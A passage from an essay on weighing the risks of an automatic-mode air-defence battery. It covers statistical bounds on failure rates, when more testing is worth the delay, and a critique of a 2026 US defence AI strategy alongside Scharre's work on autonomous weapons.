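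The number of lives that automatic mode would save is also uncertain, partly because it depends on how well the battery works, which better knowledge of the enemy can't settle. In 1991 the US Army knew roughly how many Scuds Iraq was firing, yet estimates of the share that Patriot stopped ranged from almost none to 59%. If the battery stops half as many extra attackers as its makers expect, *L* halves and so does the break-even rate.

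### Lopsided comparisons

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper confidence bound on the fleet's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which would mean 20 deaths from wrong shots over the ten weeks. An observer who had no opinion before the tests would expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000, or seven deaths. Some people would take the clean record as proof that there will be no deaths. The expected number of lives saved is also uncertain. If the chance of attack is between 2% and 30%, and between 50 and 500 lives are at stake, it ranges from 1 to 150.

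| Over ten weeks of crisis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by automatic mode | 1 | 20 | 150 |
| Expected deaths from wrong shots | 0 | 7 | 20 |

From the same evidence, a supporter of automatic mode can compare 150 lives saved with no deaths, while an opponent can compare one life saved with 20 deaths. More often the bias is less obvious, as when a safety engineer's upper bound of 20 deaths is compared with an intelligence officer's best guess of 20 lives saved. Each may have followed their profession's normal practice, but the comparison makes automatic mode look useless even though the middle estimates favour it, with 20 lives saved and 7 deaths.

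A fairer comparison starts with the middle estimates, then varies each one to see what would change the decision. In this example, raising the failure rate to its upper bound only makes the two risks equal, while lowering the threat to the bottom of its range makes automatic mode clearly harmful. The government would therefore probably learn more by questioning its estimate of the threat than by running more tests. It could still choose to be stricter about its own errors than about the enemy's attacks, as long as it did so openly.

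Dismissing the enemy threat because nothing has happened yet is the same mistake as dismissing the battery's errors for that reason, since neither record proves that the risk is zero. A base that has come through 20 crises without an attack could still face a chance of attack of up to 14% in the next one, at 95% confidence, even if all the crises were alike.

The two risks can also be linked, though many comparisons treat them as independent. If the battery shoots down an airliner or a foreign military aircraft during a tense week, it may provoke the attack its owners feared. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns of a possible "flash war", in which the two sides' automatic systems react to each other and the conflict escalates beyond human control. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* adds that stealthy autonomous weapons could make a country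 fear for its nuclear forces or their command systems.

Even a small chance of provoking a war can dominate the calculation. Suppose each wrong shot has a 1% chance of starting a war that would kill 10,000 people and would not otherwise have happened. That adds 100 expected deaths to the two in the fighter, and the break-even rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 51,000. This added risk mostly disappears once the war has begun, which is another reason to be more cautious with automatic mode in the weeks before an attack. The battery can also deter attacks, because an enemy who expects a raid to fail may decide not to launch it.

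### Why more uncertainty can mean a better chance of no failures

*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) proves that, of two systems with the same average failure rate, the more uncertain one can be more likely to get through a long period without any failure. Officials often assume instead that the more uncertain system is more dangerous.

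The fleet faces 1,000 demands in one crisis week. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no wrong shot that week is 37%. If the rate is instead equally likely to be zero or 2 in 1,000, its average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of no wrong shot rises to 57%, the average of 100% and 14%. This is because a rate of zero adds 63 percentage points, while a rate of 2 in 1,000 removes only 23 from a chance that was already low.

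Strigini and Wright show that this holds in general. If the average failure rate is *m*, the chance of no failure in *t* demands lies between two limits:

(1 − *m*)^*t* ≤ chance of no failure ≤ 1 − *m*

The lower limit applies when the assessor knows the rate exactly, and the upper limit applies when the system either never fails or always fails. In one of their examples, a system with a known rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. Another system's average rate is 100 times higher, at 1 in 100, but almost all of that comes from a 1% chance that it always fails, so its chance of surviving is close to 99%.

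An assessor who knows only the average failure rate can therefore treat it as the true rate, and the predicted chance of a clean record will, if anything, be too low. Widening the range of possible rates, which many people consider prudent, raises the predicted chance if the average stays the same.

This does not reassure a government that fears many failures. The table compares two versions of the fleet's software over a crisis week of 1,000 demands. The first has a known failure rate. The second has a 90% chance of containing no relevant fault and a 10% chance of having a failure rate of 1 in 100 demands.

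| | Known rate of 1 in 1,000 | 90% no fault, 10% rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of wrong shots | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong shots | 37% | 90% |
| Chance of five or more wrong shots | 0.4% | 10% |

If every error does the same harm, uncertainty doesn't change the break-even calculation, because the average number of wrong shots is the same with or without it. But it makes a large difference if five errors in a week would do much more than five times the harm of one, for example by causing allies to withdraw their aircraft.

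Strigini and Wright had in mind systems whose owners withdraw them after the first catastrophic failure. If the government could switch every battery to approval mode immediately after one wrong shot, the uncertain software would be the better choice, because it would cause an average of 0.1 wrong shots a week, compared with 0.63 for the software with the known rate. But several batteries could make the same mistake in one raid before anyone understood what was happening. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons could hit friendly forces much faster than people can intervene. The country might also be unable to manage without automatic mode during a war.

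People tend to prefer the predictable option even when it is worse. In experiments by Strigini, Wright and colleagues, participants choosing between games or medicines often picked the one with the narrower range of risk despite its lower chance of success. Officials have an extra reason to do so, because they can expect blame if an uncertain system turns out to be bad. Strigini and Wright discuss the Ariane 5 rocket, whose design fault made its first flight certain to fail. Critics blamed the managers much more harshly than they would have for a fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the rocket, even though a process that occasionally produces a hopeless design might otherwise produce perfect ones.

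### When further testing is worth the delay

Testing is worth the delay if it could change the decision and if the harm avoided would, on average, exceed the protection lost while waiting. More tests would achieve nothing for software known to fail at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, but they could achieve a lot for the software in the last table, whose failure rate is uncertain.

Suppose the government must decide whether to use the uncertain software for the ten weeks of crisis, and each error kills two people. If it switches the software on at once, the software saves 20 lives on average and its errors kill 20 people on average. If the government first runs 300 tests, at 100 a day, it loses three days of protection, which would have saved about one life. However, software with the fault has only a 5% chance of passing, and the government would keep automatic mode off if the software failed.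 Testing first therefore raises the average net saving from zero to about 16 lives.

A further 300 tests would leave the result at about 16 lives, because the first 300 have already exposed nearly all the faulty cases, and another 300 after that would bring it slightly below 16. The best time to stop therefore comes long before the 3,000 tests needed to show, without prior knowledge, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This holds only because the assessor had good reason at the start to believe that the software had either a frequent fault or none.

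The answer changes if the attack, still with a 10% chance, will come in the next three days or not at all. Waiting for the tests would give up all 20 lives that automatic mode would be expected to save, while wrong shots over those three days would kill about one person on average. The government should switch on automatic mode and run the tests afterwards. In peacetime, a delay of three days or three months gives up very little protection, so most of the testing should happen then.

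For airliners, the 300,000 clean tests would take more than eight years at 100 a day. A government in a crisis can protect airliners much sooner by keeping them away from the battery, as Pakistan did when it closed its airspace in 2019. This is costly and annoys airlines, but it cuts the number of civil tracks to almost zero and works however badly the software handles airliners. If the airspace must stay open, the government can use automatic mode for shorter periods.

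### The risk of moving too slowly

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told officials in its January 2026 AI strategy to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough" are greater than those of "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum covers military AI in general, from office software to planning attacks. It doesn't define "imperfect alignment" or give figures for either risk.

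The argument for the instruction is reasonable. An armed force that takes years to approve each update may lose to one that adapts in weeks, and the memorandum calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Excalibur's collapse in Ukraine shows how quickly an enemy can defeat a weapon that isn't updated. Some delays also reduce protection without producing useful evidence. But the argument supports speed where the likely harm from an error is small or where the armed force can quickly undo it. It can't establish in advance that every military use of AI meets one of these conditions, and a battery beside an air route probably doesn't.

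The same memorandum tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Taken literally, this could distort the break-even calculation by replacing the real chance of an attack with certainty. For the ten weeks of crisis in the fighter example, the break-even rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A fleet that fired on 1 friendly or civil aircraft in 200 would then look acceptable, but if the real chance of attack were 10%, the fleet would kill 100 people to save 20.

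The Department of War also wants arrangements that let it deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A range that flew 100 tracks a day could complete 3,000 tests in that time if it started immediately and nothing went wrong. That might be enough for a system whose errors kill two people, but it would be far too few for one that could destroy airliners. It would also leave no time to repair a fault and test again.

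Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since the memorandum also requires officials to measure AI's effect on military missions. But it requires the main projects' monthly reports to measure deployment speed and operational cycle time, and it doesn't require a failure rate. An officer who has to report speed every month but never has to report reliability will probably pay more attention to speed.

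Scharre also thinks that armed forces should count the risk of not using autonomous weapons. In the 2016 report, Scharre sees clear value in supervised defences, because large missile attacks can overwhelm human operators. Scharre is less sure of the value of unsupervised weapons, since a person in a nearby aircraft or vehicle could often approve their targets over a short-range, jam-resistant radio link. Scharre argues that the military need for an autonomous weapon must be "quite high" to justify the risk, because failures are inevitable over a long enough period.

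Scharre notes that an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may sound safe to policymakers but would mean hundreds of incidents in a campaign with millions of encounters. The break-even formula accounts for this because it includes *N*. Scharre also advises policymakers to distrust any precise estimate of such a rare risk, and this advice applies equally well to estimates of the enemy threat.

When both risks are well measured, Scharre and the Department of War could compare them and reach the same answer. They differ most when measurements are missing, because the Department of War assumes that delay is the greater danger, while Scharre wants evidence of military need before anyone accepts the risk. Scharre's approach suits the battery better in the weeks before an attack, when the fleet can do harm every day and a wrong shot might start the war. The case for speed is much stronger once missiles are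 arriving.

Scharre notes that a weaker state facing an enemy that could destroy it may reasonably accept bigger operational risks than a secure state would. Much of that difference can be entered in the formula as a higher chance of attack and a larger loss. But people who agree on every estimate may still disagree about how much weight to give to what they don't know.
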